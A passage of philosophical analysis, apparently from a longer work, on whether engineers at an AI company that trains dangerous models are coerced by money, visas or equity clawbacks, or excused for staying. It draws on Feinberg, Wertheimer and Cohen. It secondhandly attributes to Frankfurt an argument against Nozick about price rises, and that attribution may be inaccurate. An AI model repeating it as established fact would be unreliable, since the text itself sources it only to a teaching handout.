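Dani owes $120,000. The company offers her a $300,000 salary and a $2 million grant that vests over four years. If she declines the offer, she expects to find within about four months an ordinary software job that pays $140,000 a year. She would earn about $2.7 million less over four years, but she has none of that money yet.

She can also ask for a job on a safer team, or ask to see the company's exit papers before she decides. The company might withdraw the offer because she asked, but she would be no worse off than before it contacted her.

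Dani could manage her debt on the lower salary. She would repay about $1,400 a month at 7 percent interest over ten years, and she would take home about $8,200 a month if she pays 30 percent in tax. Joel Feinberg is the philosopher most likely to say that the company's offer coerces her, because he thinks an offer coerces someone who must accept it or suffer an unacceptable consequence. In his example, a millionaire offers to pay for the treatment that a poor woman's child needs to survive, but only if she has sex with him. A smaller salary is far less serious than losing a child, so even Feinberg should conclude that Dani is free to refuse.

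Recruiters can make refusing feel harder. Suppose one tells Dani that her grant will shrink by $200,000 unless she accepts by Friday. According to a teaching handout on Frankfurt, he argued against Nozick that a merchant who raises his prices makes his customers worse off than before without threatening them. By the same reasoning, the recruiter is making Dani a worse offer rather than threatening her, and she can still refuse, though she may feel rushed.

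An applicant who can't pay for food and rent while she looks for other work has a partial excuse for accepting the job. The excuse lasts only until she finds another job, and she should keep applying after she starts.

### Changing one fact

Suppose a rival offers to replace whatever Nora forfeits. If she objected only to her own company, she could leave without losing money and would have no excuse for staying. But she thinks models like this are dangerous whoever builds them. If the rival wants her to train one, she would still be contributing after she moved, and stopping would still mean giving up $5.4 million.

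A similar buyout could matter more to Greg. If a company outside AI promised to replace his vested equity, he could refuse to sign without serious loss. Wertheimer would say that nobody was coercing him, because he had a reasonable alternative, and his full excuse for signing would disappear. The AI company's threat would still be just as wrongful. Kavita needs a visa sponsor more than she needs money, and Dani has no equity to replace.

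If a hospital agrees to employ Kavita and files its petition, she can start there at once without giving up her home or her place in the green card queue. Her visa then no longer excuses her if she stays at the AI company for the higher pay. The new sponsor would need to offer her different work, because moving to another company that trains dangerous models would solve only her immigration problem.

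There may not be enough sponsors for everyone. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that each worker may be free to leave the working class even though workers as a group are not. If 40 engineers like Kavita want to leave and the hospital has one job, any of them could apply, but 39 will have to stay or look elsewhere. Whoever gets the offer loses the partial excuse, but the others still have it if they keep looking.

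Learning of the danger only after joining would help Kavita more than Nora. Kavita wouldn't be at fault for her situation, so she would have a full excuse for staying while she looked for a sponsor. Nora wouldn't be to blame for joining, and she would deserve a few weeks to check whether her fears were justified. After that she could leave as easily as before. Greg would have an excuse for whatever he did before he knew, but his excuse for signing wouldn't change. Dani would have a good salary to live on while she looked for another job, so a few months should be enough.

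Suppose all three employees had a protected channel for reporting the danger anonymously to the state attorney general, with a right to sue if the company retaliated. Greg could warn the government without breaking an enforceable promise, so he would lose his excuse for telling nobody, though he could still refrain from criticizing the company publicly. Kavita would also have little excuse for not reporting, but she would still need a sponsor before she resigned. Nora already had no excuse for staying quiet inside the company. For all three, reporting the danger would not make up for continuing to train the model.

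### When several constraints fall on one person

Suppose Kavita has $10 million in the bank but the same visa, the same son and no new sponsor. Her money wouldn't extend the 60 days, but it would pay for a good immigration lawyer and, if the lawyer couldn't help her stay, a house near a good school in another country. She would never need to work again. Her son would still lose his friends and have to start again, but families often move a child for much less serious reasons. The disruption to him might excuse her for staying in her job until the end of the school year, but not for several more years.

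The $10 million would help her refuse only if she kept it afterward. If it were unvested equity, resigning would leave her with the same $30,000 and 60 days. An outsider who looked only at her total pay might think she could easily afford to leave.

How much savings help also depends on immigration status. Kavita's $30,000 would last longer than her grace period, so another $30,000 would do little to help her stay in the country. A citizen with the same expenses and only $5,000 would run out of money in about three weeks, but she could stay and take any job she found. An extra $30,000 would give her four more months to look for one. To judge what either of them could reasonably do, one has to know whether her money or her permission to stay would run out first.

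Two constraints can also be worse together than their separate losses suggest. If Greg had Kavita's visa, the company would be threatening to cancel his $800,000 just when he might need it to move his family abroad. He would have seven days to consult an employment lawyer while looking for a sponsor. His excuse for signing would be even stronger.

An employee with several constraints can misjudge which one is keeping her in her job. An engineer with Kavita's visa and Nora's $9 million in equity might say that she stays because of her visa. But if she would still wait three years for her equity to vest after receiving a green card, the visa is not her main reason for staying.
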